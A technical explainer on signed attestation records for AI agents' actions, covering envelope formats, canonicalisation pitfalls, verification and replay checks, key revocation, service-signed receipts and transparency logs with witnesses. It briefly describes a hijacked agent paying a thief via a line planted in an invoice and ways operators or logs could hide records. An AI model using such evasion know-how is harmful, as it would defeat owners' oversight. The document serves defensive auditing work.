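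A proxy run by the same operator as the agent is only partly separate from it. The proxy protects the hosting firm and A against a hijacked agent, but it doesn't protect A against the hosting firm, which can make the proxy sign anything. A could run the proxy itself while the firm runs the agent, and A would then have a record that the firm can't edit. But how separate a signer is also depends on who is in the dispute. If A and B disagree, the proxy belongs to A, and B has little reason to trust its records more than A's word.

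### Signers that the operator does not control

The runtime has access to the whole process, but the operator controls it. The hosting firm doesn't control an independent witness or a service that signs for the calls it receives, but these signers have access to less information. The currency service handles only the request for a rate and its own reply, not the invoices or the payment file. A witness that receives only a digest can show that some data existed at a certain time, but not whether the data was a payment file or a photograph.

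A careful owner would therefore want both the agent's own traces and the receipts that services sign, and Figuera proposes comparing the two. If the agent's trace lists a call to the currency service but the service has signed nothing, either the trace is false or the service has failed to report. The comparison depends on services taking part, and in May 2026 none participated in Sello, Figuera's protocol for such receipts. Services have to do the work of signing, while the benefit goes mostly to other companies' customers.

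Hardware can strengthen a signer that stays with the operator. A trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor, can provide remote attestation, which lets B check that the hosting firm is running the published version of the runtime or proxy.

### Where existing projects put the key

Most current projects sign on the operator's side. An operator can install a proxy without asking anyone, whereas service-signed receipts require every service the agent calls to cooperate.

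Pipelock is a proxy that the operator controls, if the operator isolates it properly. Waldrep says signing by an independent third party is planned but not shipped, and hasn't decided who the third party would be.

The Agent Passport System has changed since May, when Figuera's survey classed its action receipts as signed by the agent. In the July draft, the agent signs a record of what it intends to do, and the gateway signs two more, one for its decision and one for the result it observed. This division is sensible because only the agent can declare its intention, and Pidlisnyi states that the declaration doesn't establish that the action took place. The gateway's result record covers only what came back to the gateway, so other evidence is needed to show whether the money reached the supplier's bank.

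Agent Receipts began with a proxy on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In *Every MCP Tool Call My AI Makes Now Gets a Signed Receipt*, Jongerius says that an agent's own logs are claims rather than evidence, and that users can verify a receipt "after the fact" without trusting the proxy. But they must still trust the proxy when it signs. The background process released in May keeps the key away from the programs that report events, but it runs on the same machine as those programs.

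Signet, another toolkit for MCP, at first signed tool calls with only the agent's key. Its developer, who posts as willamhou, describes a move to receipts that both the agent and the server sign. If somebody else ran the server, its signature would put Signet in the same position as the services in Figuera's scheme. But the project describes server signatures as an option "when you control both sides", and also offers a proxy that adds the second signature locally, so one operator may hold both keys in either set-up.

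Farley gives a stricter test for outside evidence quoted in a receipt, and it also works for second signatures. The recipient should get the second key from somewhere other than the receipt, check the signature with it, and have its own grounds for believing that the first signer doesn't control that key. Two different keys are not enough, because one signer can generate both. A Signet receipt with two signatures from A's own machines would fail.

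Farley's format was designed for a proxy between the agent and its tools, again under the operator's control. The August 2026 version lists eleven implementations, but eight come from Farley's organisation, ScopeBlind, and its Veritas Acta project. The other three don't sign receipts; Microsoft's toolkit, for instance, only reads them. Like the Agent Passport System, the specification is an individual's Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. As of June, the task force had not put Farley's draft on any path to becoming a published standard.

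Several of ScopeBlind's implementations are plug-ins for agent frameworks such as LangChain and Google's Agent Development Kit. They wrap tool calls from inside the agent's software, so the runtime signs the receipts rather than a separate proxy. A recipient may be unable to tell which one signed, since both kinds of receipt can have the same fields and both verify. Pipelock's receipts likewise look the same whether or not the operator gave the proxy its own user account. The receipt doesn't show where the key was, so B has to find out from a contract with A, an auditor's inspection of the deployment, or a hardware attestation.

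## The parts of an attestation record and how it is checked

Company B can't tell from a record where A keeps its signing key, but it can check most other things itself using the record, the payment file and a list of keys it already holds. The names of the parts vary between attestation schemes for agents, but most schemes have the same eight parts.

| Component | In the payment example | What goes wrong without it |
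|---|---|---|
| Observation point | The step at which the payment file leaves A's runtime | The signer has only the agent's word for what happened |
| Subject | The digest h3 | An attacker can attach a genuine record to a different file |
| Predicate | The claim about the file, such as when it left and what the agent had read | B knows that A signed something, but not what A meant |
| Signer and key | A's runtime and its private key | Anyone can write a record in A's name |
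| Envelope | The wrapper around the record and its signature | B can't tell which bytes the signature covers or how to read them |
| Storage | One copy with the file, another in B's archive | Nobody can produce the record when a dispute starts |
| Key registry | B's list of operators and their public keys | An impostor's record verifies against the impostor's own key |
| Verification rules | The checks B runs, and what it does when one fails | Two verifiers can disagree about the same record |

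Storage is the least settled of these. SLSA recommends one format for the envelope and another for the statement inside it, but still lists the convention for storing and finding attestations as undecided. For a payment file, the simplest option is to send the record with the file. B then has to refuse any file that arrives without a record, because an attacker who can't forge a record can still remove it.

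### The statement

A common format for the record itself comes from in-toto, an open-source project for securing the steps between a program's source code and the finished product. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four fields. For the payment file they might look like this, with short descriptions in angle brackets in place of the long identifiers and digests:

```
{
  "_type": "<in-toto Statement, version 1>",
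  "subject": [
    { "name": "payments-2026-12-05.json",
      "digest": { "sha256": "<h3>" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "<company A's payment-file claim, version 1>",
  "predicate": {
    "releasedAt": "2026-12-05T09:14:00Z",
    "invoices": "<h1>",
    "currencyReply": "<h2>"
  }
}
```

The predicate type identifies the definition of the predicate's fields, so that B's software can read them. Any project can create a predicate type. Software that doesn't recognize the type can still find every statement about a given file, because the subject has the same form in all of them.

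Only the digest ties the statement to the file. The name is optional, and renaming the file makes no difference unless B's own rules depend on names. A subject may list several digests of the same file, made with different hash functions, and under the specification the file matches if any one of them agrees. If B's software still accepts SHA-1, though, an attacker who can produce two files with the same SHA-1 digest can substitute one for the other, even though their SHA-256 digests differ. The verifier should therefore use its own list of acceptable hash functions, which in practice usually contains only SHA-256.

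*in-toto / DSSE Attestations* describes how Patchwork, an audit tool for coding-agent sessions, uses the format. For each commit (a saved set of changes to a code base), Patchwork can issue a Statement whose subject is the commit's identifier. The predicate includes the number of events in the session, the number of risky actions at each severity level, and whether the session passed. Version 0.6.9 signs with a shared-secret HMAC, so outsiders can read the Statement but can't verify it. The documentation acknowledges this and says a later release will have a public-key signature.

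### Two envelopes

SLSA recommends wrapping in-toto Statements in DSSE, the Dead Simple Signing Envelope. It has three fields: the payload, the payload's type, and one or more signatures. *DSSE Protocol* (2024) defines the signature as

signature = Sign(private key, PAE(type, payload))

where PAE joins a fixed tag, the length of the type, the type, the length of the payload and the payload, with a space between them. If the payload were just the words "hello world", labelled with in-toto's type, the signer would sign this line:

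`DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 11 hello world`

The lengths ensure that two different pairs of type and payload never produce the same text. Schaad's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE)* illustrates the danger with the strings "AB" and "CDE", which join into the same text as "ABC" and "DE".

Signing the type also prevents an attacker from passing off one kind of message as another. Suppose A's key signs both price quotes and payment orders, and both are JSON with a payee and an amount. If the signature didn't cover the type, an attacker could relabel a quote as an order, and B's software might pay it. The protocol advises against generic types such as plain JSON because they wouldn't distinguish the two.

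Software must also pass on exactly the payload it has verified, without reopening the envelope to fetch it. An attacker might add a second payload field to the envelope. Many JSON parsers accept duplicate fields, but some keep the first and others the last. If B's checker reads the genuine payload and B's payment program then opens the envelope with another parser, the payment program may act on the attacker's version. Similar attacks have affected signed XML, where the signature check reads one part of a document and the application reads another. *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class* (Brömme, 2026) cites an analysis of fourteen frameworks for SAML, a single sign-on standard, that found eleven of them vulnerable.

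The binary counterpart of DSSE is COSE_Sign1, the single-signer format in Schaad's standard. COSE uses CBOR, a compact binary relative of JSON. A COSE_Sign1 message is an array of four items:

1. protected headers, such as the name of the signature algorithm
2. unprotected headers, such as a key identifier
3. the payload
4. the signature

The signer signs a separate array containing the text "Signature1", the protected headers, any external data, and the payload. Anyone can change the unprotected headers without invalidating the signature, so they are suitable only for hints and for data that can be verified on its own.

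External data is information that both sides know but the message doesn't contain. A could use B's name as the external data. If someone forwarded the record to another payments firm, C, the signature check would fail because C would put its own name into the computation. The payload can also travel separately, with a null value in its place in the array. A could then send B the payment file in its usual form, with a small signed message beside it.

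In its usual JSON form, DSSE encodes the payload as base64 text, which makes the payload about a third longer. A company that already uses JSON for everything will probably find DSSE easier to inspect and debug, while COSE suits large numbers of small records.

### Why the encoding matters

DSSE and COSE treat the payload as an opaque string of bytes, so relays don't need to rewrite it. Other schemes leave the record as ordinary JSON and add the signature as another field. *AEX* (2026), a design for attesting the responses of language-model services, does this so that existing software can still read the rest of the response. Since a relay may rewrite that JSON, the signer and verifier must hash a canonical encoding of it instead of the bytes as sent.

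Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define one for JSON. JCS removes the spaces between items, sorts field names at every level, writes numbers as JavaScript would print them, leaves the content of strings alone, and encodes the result in UTF-8. Suppose A's runtime writes the first line below and a relay turns it into the second:

```
{"payee": "Supplier GmbH", "amount": 10800.00}
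{"amount":10800.0,"payee":"Supplier GmbH"}
```

JCS turns both into the same bytes:

```
{"amount":10800,"payee":"Supplier GmbH"}
```

*Same Data, Different Bytes* (2026) applies the idea to datasets that agents publish. Its proposed identifier stays the same when 34 becomes 34.0 but changes when 34 becomes 43.

Brömme distinguishes two kinds of encoding failure, one where several byte sequences have the same meaning and one where a single byte sequence has several meanings. The rewritten payment order is a mild case of the first kind, because without JCS, B's check fails when it should pass. The second kind is worse, since a check can pass when it should fail.

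Careless use of JCS can cause that. JavaScript's number format represents whole numbers exactly only up to 2^53, about 9 × 10^15. If A writes 16-digit account numbers as JSON numbers, 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 have the same canonical form. If A signs an order for one account and an attacker substitutes the other, the digest still matches. If B's payment program reads long numbers exactly, it pays the attacker. JCS requires applications to put such numbers in strings. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a protocol for messages that carry signed evidence between agents, requires the receiver to refuse any message with an integer outside the safe range.

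Strings bring back some of the original problem because JCS doesn't change their content. Rundgren and colleagues suggest putting sums of money in strings too, to avoid rounding, but "10800.00" and "10800.0" then count as different again, so the two companies have to agree on the number of decimals. Some parsers convert the date "2019-01-28T07:45:10Z" into a date object and write it back as "2019-01-28T07:45:10.000Z", which makes the signature invalid. Unicode can also represent the letter ü as either one character or a u followed by a combining mark, and JCS doesn't convert one form to the other.

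A program that always produces the same bytes from the same input is deterministic, but its output isn't necessarily canonical. Brömme's example is a program that always writes one half as "1/2" but also accepts "2/4" when reading. Liu and Yu are careful about this distinction with their prototype. It sorts the fields and strips the spaces, much like JCS, but it writes every non-English letter as an escape code, and JCS doesn't. Companies that all run the prototype's code won't notice the difference, but if an operator has an ü in its name, a verifier that uses JCS will compute different bytes and reject a genuine record.

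Agreeing on canonical JSON does not prevent every mistake. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for connecting agents across organisations, has newer signature suites that sign the canonical text itself and older ones that may hash it first, so a verifier needs the protocol version and the suite before it can check a signature. Parsers can also interpret the same input differently. Ghosh found that one JSON parser reads the number 1e400 as infinity while another returns an error, and that one common library function reads the network address 0127.0.0.1 as 87.0.0.1 while macOS reads it as 127.0.0.1. PCM does not accept such input as proof. The protocol comes with 187 test cases, and two separately written verifiers gave the same verdict on all 926 messages in Ghosh's benchmark.

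### A signed output record

The record that Liu and Yu's runtime signs is specific to agents' outputs. Here is a shortened version for the payment file, with invented values:

```
Signed by A's runtime:
  deployer        company-a
  system          payment-agent
  instance        run-4471
  created         2026-12-05T09:14:00Z
  expires         2026-12-05T10:14:00Z
  output_hash     <h3>
  nonce           5f0c92d17ab34e68c1d90b27e6f3a845
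  binding_scope   per_tool_call

Outside the signed record:
  key_id          9c2e71d0
  signature       <s>
```

The deployer is the operator, here A itself. The system field identifies the agent, and the instance field identifies the copy of it that produced the output. The output hash is the subject. The full record also has a format version, fields for the agent's history, optional fields for policies and other attributes, and a few fields that link it to the records of other agents. It has no dedicated field for input digests, so A would have to put h1 and h2 among the optional attributes to let investigators trace the payment to an invoice.

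The creation and expiry times limit how long B should act on the record. An hour is enough for a payment file, but a report that people will read for months needs a longer period or a different expiry rule.

The nonce is a random number that the runtime uses once. It has 128 bits, so even among a billion records, the chance that any two share a nonce is less than one in 10^20. Without a nonce, B could not tell a second delivery of the same order from a new order for the same amount to the same supplier, because the two files might be identical.

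The key identifier is derived from the public key and helps B find the right entry in its registry. It is outside the signed record, which is harmless as long as B checks it against the registry.

The scope label states how much of the agent's work the hash covers. Liu and Yu define four:

- `per_session` covers everything from one session. It needs only one signature, but B can't check anything until the session ends.
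- `per_turn` covers one reply.
- `per_tool_call` covers the arguments of one call, so B can check a payment order without seeing the conversation that led to it.
- `per_n_tokens` covers a span of generated text, a token being a word or part of a word. B could use it to check a long reply as it arrives.

The runtime signs the label, so nobody can change it later, but the prototype doesn't enforce what the label implies. The record lacks the position numbers that streams need, as well as session and tool-call identifiers. If A's agent sent two replies in pieces, one approving a payment to a supplier and the other declining a payment to somebody else, an attacker could move a piece from one reply to the other, and every piece would still verify. Liu and Yu tested the prototype only on complete outputs, one for each step of a workflow, and they say that anyone who wants to protect streams should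 add those fields and check them.

### Running the checks

The file and the record reach B at 09:20. B's verifier takes the following steps and stops at the first failure:

1. **Find the key.** B looks up company-a in its own registry and confirms that the key identifier matches the public key there.
2. **Check revocation.** A has not withdrawn this key.
3. **Check the signature.** B verifies it over the whole record. Until this step succeeds, B has no reason to believe any of the fields.
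4. **Check the dates.** The time is after 09:14 and before 10:14.
5. **Recompute the digest.** B hashes the payment file it received and gets h3, the value in the record.
6. **Check the nonce.** B has not seen this one before. It adds the nonce to its list and puts the file in the payment queue.

Different attacks fail at different steps:

| What happens | Where the check fails |
|---|---|
| Someone changes 10,800 to 19,800 in the file | Step 5, digest |
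| Someone changes the file and puts its new digest in the record | Step 3, signature |
| A stranger signs a record in A's name with a new key | Step 1, key |
| A thief signs with a stolen key that A has revoked, and B knows it | Step 2, revocation |
| Someone holds the file back and delivers it at 11:00 | Step 4, dates |
| Someone delivers the same file and record again at 09:40 | Step 6, nonce |
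| A line planted in an invoice makes the agent pay a thief | Nowhere |

A thief who uses A's key before B learns of the theft also passes every step, as does an honest record that is out of date but hasn't expired. Ghosh's benchmark gives an idea of how much out-of-date records matter. Of its 926 messages, 712 make a false claim, such as that some tests had passed, and the receiver checks each claim against records that the sending agent couldn't write. PCM accepted ten of the 712. In all ten, the sender cited a passing test run, but the code had since changed and the suite had failed. Ghosh chose both the sixteen kinds of lie and the rules for catching them, so the low number accepted is weaker evidence about attacks nobody has thought of yet.

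PCM's receiver can also judge a claim "unproven", rather than proven or failed, when the evidence is missing or comes only from the agent itself. B could sensibly copy this distinction. If A's runtime omitted the digest of the currency reply, B might ask A for it and hold the payment, whereas a digest that doesn't match calls for an investigation.

### Replay

B should add a nonce to its list only after the other checks have succeeded. Otherwise an attacker could copy A's record, attach it to a junk file and get it to B before the genuine payment arrives. B would reject the junk file at the digest check, but the nonce would already be on the list, so B would refuse the genuine payment too. Similarly, in PCM, a message doesn't use up a nonce if it is addressed to someone else or is in a format that the receiver can't read yet.

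The list has to contain nonces, not hashes of whole signed records. With ECDSA, a common signature method, anyone can turn a valid signature (r, s) into a second valid one, (r, n − s), without the private key, where n is a fixed public number. The altered record would have a different hash, so B would not find it in a list of hashes and would pay twice.

Expiry times keep the list short, because B can delete a nonce once the record's dates alone are enough for B to refuse it. Restarts are harder to handle. If B's verifier loses its list in a crash at 09:30, it has no record of accepting A's file at 09:20. PCM's receiver therefore refuses every message signed before its current list began, and the sender has to ask for a fresh one. By default, the receiver accepts messages up to five minutes old and stores 4,096 nonces per sender. If it has to discard a nonce early, it refuses any message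 from that sender that is as old as the message that nonce came from, or older.

All of B's servers must share one list, or an attacker could send the same file to two of them at once. The prototype in Liu and Yu checks for replays across separate deliveries only at a single verifier, and only if the company running it supplies lasting storage. Their list of fields also omits the recipient, so if A uses two payments firms, someone could copy the order sent to B and deliver it to C, whose list doesn't contain the nonce. PCM and *OpenAgenet* avoid this by signing the recipient's identity too. A could get the same protection by putting B's name in the record's optional attributes, if both firms check it.

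Creating and checking these records takes little computing time. Liu and Yu added signing to a three-step workflow in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, in which work passed from a planner to a researcher to a writer. Over 1,000 runs on a laptop, signing averaged 0.171 milliseconds per step, and verifying the chain of three records took 0.832 milliseconds. The steps produced fixed text without calling a model, so these figures cover only the attestation work. A model would have taken hundreds of milliseconds or more to write each answer.

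### Whose key it is

Every check depends on B getting A's public key from somewhere other than the sender. Many formats let the sender enclose a public key with the record. If the verifier uses that key, an impostor can put "company-a" in the deployer field, sign with a new key and enclose the matching public key, and the signature will pass the check.

In in-toto's *Validation model*, the verifier starts with its own list of recognised attesters and their keys. It ignores any signature that matches none of those keys, and it takes the attester's name in the result from its list, not from the attestation. Key identifiers cannot replace this list, because DSSE and COSE both treat them as hints that narrow the search for a key, and Schaad warns that several keys may share the same identifier.

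Enclosing a key is safe if B can verify it through something B already trusts. IETF's *Signature-Keys* (2026), a draft on sending keys along with signed web messages, covers arrangements from pseudonymous keys to chains of certificates. If A encloses a certificate from an authority that B accepts, B can use the key in it. B can tell from a bare key only that the same unknown party signed two messages. That may be enough to recognise an anonymous service when it returns, but not for a payment.

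B's registry will contain other companies' keys, and one of those companies could sign a record that names A as the deployer. A verifier that tries every key in the registry until one validates the signature would accept that record. B has to look up the key under the name in the record, or check afterwards that the key belongs to the company named. *OpenAgenet* requires the named signer, the holder of the key and the known identity of the sender to match. Schaad leaves this check to the application, so a COSE library may report a valid signature without doing it.

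The registry should also refuse defective public keys. Ed25519, the signature method used in both PCM and Liu and Yu's prototype, has a few keys for which anyone can create a signature that verifies on every message, and many libraries don't check for them. An operator that registered such a key could later disown anything signed with it, since anyone could have made the signature.

### Custody, rotation and revocation

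Besides running the signer separately from the agent, A can keep the private key in a key-management service or a hardware security module, which signs on request without releasing the key. An intruder can then misuse the key only during the intrusion, and A may be able to use the service's log of requests to identify which signatures to disown.

Companies routinely replace their keys to limit the damage from a theft nobody has noticed. B will still want to check last year's records after A has changed its key, so the new key can't overwrite the old one. In Figuera's protocol, each new key gets a new identifier, and the old keys stay in the registry for checking old receipts. The registry's operator signs the whole registry so that nobody can insert a key undetected on the way to the verifier.

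Verifiers in Figuera's scheme may keep a copy of the registry for up to 24 hours, which is convenient but delays the effect of a revocation. If A discovers at noon that its key has been stolen and revokes it at once, a verifier that fetched its copy at 11:59 may keep accepting the thief's signatures until 11:59 the next day. B could reasonably rely on a day-old copy when it reads a report, but should fetch a new one before it sends money.

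Once A's key is revoked, B must also decide whether to accept A's earlier records. If B rejects them all, A loses its evidence of years of honest payments. If B accepts everything dated before the theft, it also accepts any records the thief backdated. B therefore needs evidence of the date from someone who doesn't hold the key. One source is a timestamping authority, which signs a statement that a particular digest existed at a particular time. An RFC published in February 2026 standardizes how to attach such a timestamp to a COSE message. Figuera uses the time at which a public log recorded the receipt, which a thief with the service's key can't change.

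## Records signed by the services an agent calls, and public logs

A receipt signed by the currency service gives company A evidence from a source other than the hosting firm, but the receipt still has to reach A. If the service returns it to the agent, the hosting firm can discard it, and the service may have no other way to send it to A. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service encrypts the receipt so that only A can read it, then publishes it in a public log, where A can retrieve it without the firm's help.

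### How a receipt reaches the owner

Sello relies on the authorisation token, a signed credential that the agent presents with each call. The token's issuer adds a public encryption key, whose private counterpart only A holds, and usually a list of logs. When the agent asks for the dollar rate, the currency service goes through these steps:

1. It checks the issuer's signature on the token.
2. It looks up the rate, or refuses if its own rules forbid the request.
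3. It writes an action receipt, a short record of the call with the digests of the request and the reply.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the public key from the token.
5. It puts the encrypted receipt in a COSE_Sign1 envelope and signs it with its own key. The protected header contains the key's identifier, the address of the log and the SHA-256 digest of the token.
6. It submits the envelope to a log on the token's list.
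7. The log enters the envelope and returns a proof that it has done so.

To find its receipts, A hashes its own copy of the token and queries each log it trusts for entries with that digest. For each entry, A checks that the address in the header matches the log that returned the entry, that the log's proof is valid, and that the signature verifies with the service's key from the registry. A then decrypts the receipt. Decryption also uses the protected header and fails if anyone has changed the header. Without this check, a rival service could replace the currency service's signature on the encrypted receipt with its own and appear to have supplied the rate.

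A's encryption key has to be inside the token because A can't trust the agent to supply it. If a hijacked agent or a dishonest hosting firm supplied a different key, the currency service would write an accurate receipt that A couldn't open. The issuer's signature covers the whole token, so swapping the key makes the token invalid, and the service refuses the call. This protection fails if the hosting firm issues the tokens, since it can then put in any key it likes. A should issue them itself or use an identity provider that the firm doesn't control.

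Figuera timed the protocol on an Apple M2 laptop that was also doing other work. The test used a mock log inside the same program, so the timings include no network delay. Over ten runs of 1,000 receipts, the median time was about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. The signed envelope is 467 bytes, however large the request and reply are, because it contains only their digests. A service that handles 1,000 calls a second would use nearly half of one processor core to create receipts. Checking 100,000 receipts, perhaps a day's worth, would take about 32 seconds.

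A real log is much slower. Rekor, the public log of the software-signing project Sigstore, takes a few seconds to return a proof because it processes entries in batches, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*. Figuera suggests that the service answer the agent at once and submit the receipt in the background. But if the service crashes or loses its connection just after replying, the agent may act on a rate whose receipt never reaches the log.

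### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The log has to prove to A that it contains a particular receipt without sending A everything else. A hash chain, the simplest kind of tamper-evident record, is bad at this. Each link combines the previous link with the digest of the next record, so if d1, d2 and d3 are the digests of three records, the links are:

```
c1 = H(d1)
c2 = H(c1, d2)
c3 = H(c2, d3)
```

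Changing the first record changes every link after it, and anyone who has kept c3 can detect the change. But to confirm that the first record belongs to a chain of a million records, A needs the digests of all the other records, which total about 32 megabytes.

A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised, makes the proof much shorter. It combines the digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single digest remains, the root. With eight entries the tree looks like this:

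```
                     root
                /            \
            d1-4              d5-8
           /    \            /    \
        d1-2    d3-4      d5-6    d7-8
        /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
       d1  d2  d3  d4    d5  d6  d7  d8
```

Suppose the currency service's receipt is the sixth entry. The log sends A three digests, d5, d7-8 and d1-4, and A works its way up:

```
d6   = H(receipt)
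d5-6 = H(d5, d6)
d5-8 = H(d5-6, d7-8)
root = H(d1-4, d5-8)
```

If the result equals the root that the log has signed, the receipt is in the tree. To fake the proof for a receipt that isn't there, the operator would have to find different data with the same digest somewhere along the path. (Real logs also put one byte in front of an entry and a different byte in front of a pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as an entry.)

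Doubling the number of entries in the log adds one digest to the proof. The proof contains 3 digests for a log with 8 entries and 20 digests, or 640 bytes, for a log with 1,048,576 entries.

The operator can also use the tree to prove that it has only added entries to the log. When a ninth entry arrives, the new root is H(old root, d9). Someone who kept the old root needs only d9 to confirm that the new tree contains the same eight entries in the same order. If the operator has altered the sixth entry, hashing the old root with d9 won't produce the new root. This is called a consistency proof, and its size grows as slowly with the size of the tree as that of an inclusion proof.

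### Who does what

Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues define standard roles for such logs in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, which the IETF published in June 2026 as RFC 9943. The architecture is commonly called SCITT, after the working group that produced it, Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. Its examples come from software supply, but the design works for signed statements about anything. In late November, the group's document list, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, included 39 related drafts, many of them for agents.

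Sello doesn't depend on SCITT, but its parts correspond closely:

| SCITT term | In the payment example |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The currency service |
| Signed statement | Its action receipt, in the signed envelope |
| Transparency service | The log and whoever runs it |
| Receipt | The log's signed proof that the entry is in its tree |
| Transparent statement | The action receipt with the log's proof attached |
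| Auditor | Anyone who goes through the log and checks that the operator followed the rules |

SCITT's "receipt" is better called a "log receipt", because it is easy to confuse with the currency service's action receipt. The main part of a log receipt is the list of digests from the Merkle proof. A sample in the RFC, for the last of eight entries, contains three digests. A can check a log receipt offline with the log's public key, even years later if it has kept that key.

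The transparency service must verify the issuer's signature and apply its own registration policy before adding a statement to the log. The policy and the list of accepted issuers must also be in the log, so that an auditor can repeat each decision. The service doesn't have to be able to read the statement, which may be encrypted, as Sello's receipts are. Registration therefore proves who made a statement but not that it is true.

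Issuers can also choose what to register. The currency service could sign receipts for all its calls but submit only those that make it look good. Birkholz and colleagues advise recipients to accept a signed statement only if they can find a log receipt for it from a log they trust. This advice is more useful to a software customer, who can refuse to install the program, than to A, whose agent has already made the call.

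A companion draft, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), specifies how programs communicate with the log. A log may accept a submission before it has finished recording it, so the draft requires clients that need to detect lost submissions to check later that a log receipt exists. In Sello, the currency service would have to do this check, since A doesn't know that a receipt is coming.

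### Split views and witnesses

The log's operator signs the root, and a dishonest operator could sign two different roots. It could show A a tree with the currency service's receipt as the sixth entry and show a court a tree with a different sixth entry. Each tree would be internally consistent, and each proof would verify. SCITT calls this equivocation. Non-equivocation means that every proof the log gives out comes from one sequence of entries, the same for everyone.

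A can't detect a split view alone, because A sees only one of the versions. Most logs rely on witnesses to compare them. A witness is an outside party that receives each checkpoint, which is the log's signed root and number of entries. It checks the consistency proof against the last checkpoint it signed, and adds its own signature if the log has only added entries since then. This takes little work, because the witness stores one checkpoint per log and never reads the entries.

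One witness's signature shows that the log has been append-only as far as that witness could see. The operator might still be showing other people a different version. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that recipients need signatures from several witnesses to rule that out.

Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* gives a working example, adding a log to a directory of public encryption keys. The directory's client program accepts a checkpoint if two of three named witnesses have signed it. Any two pairs of these witnesses share at least one member, so clients can accept two conflicting versions of the log only if at least one witness has signed both.

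The common member has to be honest, but Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, runs both the log and one of the three witnesses. If Geomys turned dishonest, it could send one version of the log to the first outside witness and another to the second, then add its own witness signature to both, giving each version the two signatures it needs. A could prevent this by requiring all three signatures when it monitors such a log, but its monitoring would then stall whenever one witness was offline.

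Counting devices is also a poor way to judge independence. Transparency.dev describes fifteen purpose-built witness devices held by various custodians, but TrustFabric, a team at Google, operates the whole network. A therefore has fifteen witnesses against a fault in one device, but may have only one against a decision by TrustFabric. The site calls for more independent operators.

### Receipts that the log doesn't return

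A proof of inclusion confirms that a receipt is in the log, but not that A has received every receipt it should have, a property called completeness. Suppose the log has 20 entries under A's token digest and returns only ten. Their signatures and proofs all verify, and nothing in them indicates that ten more entries exist.

The operator may have withheld the other receipts on purpose, its search index may have missed them, or the currency service may have sent them to a log that A didn't query. Figuera considers all three possible, and says that Sello's adapter for Rekor can discover receipts but doesn't prove that the set is complete. A has three possible remedies.

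The most convenient option would be for the log's operator to sign an answer such as "These are all the entries with this token digest among the first 5,000,000." The signature wouldn't guarantee that the answer was true, but A could use it to prove the operator wrong if another matching entry later turned up in that range. Figuera hoped that the SCITT interface would develop in this direction, but it hasn't so far. The June 2026 draft by Birkholz and colleagues lets a client fetch the log's keys, register a statement and fetch a log receipt by its identifier, but not search the log.

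A stronger version would include a proof that the list is complete. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains that an ordinary log can't provide such a proof for the entries that meet a condition, and recommends a verifiable map. This is a second tree, arranged by search term, that lets the operator prove a list contains everything stored under A's token digest. Someone still has to rebuild the map from the log periodically to check that the operator put every entry in the right place. Valsorda is working on a design of this type, Verifiable Indexes, and expected it to be ready for production use before the end of 2026.

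A can also download the whole log and search it locally. A would detect an operator that left out an entry, because the root A recomputes from the downloaded entries wouldn't match the signed root. The download grows as other companies use the log. At 467 bytes each, 100 million receipts take up about 47 gigabytes, and nearly all of them are for other companies' calls. Valsorda considers full downloads acceptable for a small directory of keys but a problem for the logs that record website certificates. A could pay a monitoring firm to download the log for many customers at once, but would then rely on the firm's searches instead of the log operator's.

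The third remedy is for the currency service to send each receipt to several logs. A then queries all of them, and a receipt stays hidden only if every log that received it withholds it. The service has more to submit and the logs have more to store. In Sello, the service would also have to sign a separate envelope for each log, since the signed header contains one log's address and A rejects an envelope from anywhere else. Using several logs doesn't help if the service never submitted the receipt.

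For payments, downloading the log is the best of the three options today if the log is small. The other two depend on features or cooperation that A can't provide on its own.

### Missing entries at the end

An operator that can't delete log entries can still hide the most recent ones. Sigsum (2021), a project that builds logs of signatures, describes how this works even when witnesses prevent split views. Suppose the witnesses have signed checkpoints a, b, c, d, e and f. When A's monitor requests the latest, the operator returns c. The checkpoint is genuine and its signatures verify, but A doesn't see anything logged after it. If A tries to download the whole log, it gets only the entries up to c, and their root matches the one in the checkpoint.

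The remedy is to check when the witnesses signed. Valsorda's directory publishes a new checkpoint at least once a day, even if nothing has changed, so a monitor can treat any checkpoint older than a day as suspicious. The directory's monitoring program lacked this check at first, and adding it took 15 lines of code.

Hash chains share this weakness, as Farley pointed out. *CLL* (Checkpointed Local Log, 2026) offers a partial fix for operators who keep their own records. The operator signs checkpoints of its local log and sends them to a witness, which can be a SCITT transparency service. If A's hosting firm did this every hour, it could no longer remove records from before the latest checkpoint without contradicting it. It could still remove records added since then, up to an hour's worth.

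*Disclosure Evidence* (2026), a draft on auditing access to data, says that detecting a cut always requires a number from outside the file. It proposes comparing the receipts a gateway issued with counts the data source made independently, but concedes that one party often runs both the gateway and the source and can suppress the counts. A's accounts department may already have a suitable number. If the currency company bills A for 40 calls in November and A can find only 39 receipts, one is missing. The currency company has a commercial reason to bill for every call it handled.

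### Calls that leave no receipt, and receipts for calls that never happened

A can't find a call in the log if no service wrote a receipt for it. If a hijacked agent emails A's invoices to a stranger through an ordinary mail server, the log has no record of it. The hosting firm can also hide calls from A by opening its own account with the currency service and having the agent use the firm's token. The service signs receipts for those calls, but it encrypts them to the firm, and A doesn't know which token digest to search for.

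Figuera sketches a possible remedy in which the token lists certain services that must send a short "heartbeat" receipt every so many seconds while the agent is working, whether or not it has called them. If the heartbeats stop, A knows that something is suppressing receipts. Sello doesn't implement this, and Figuera acknowledges that the operator might drop the heartbeats too. A steady heartbeat from the currency service also shows only that its receipts are getting through, so A still can't tell whether the agent has emailed a stranger. To control that, A needs a firewall or gateway that lets the agent reach only services that sign.

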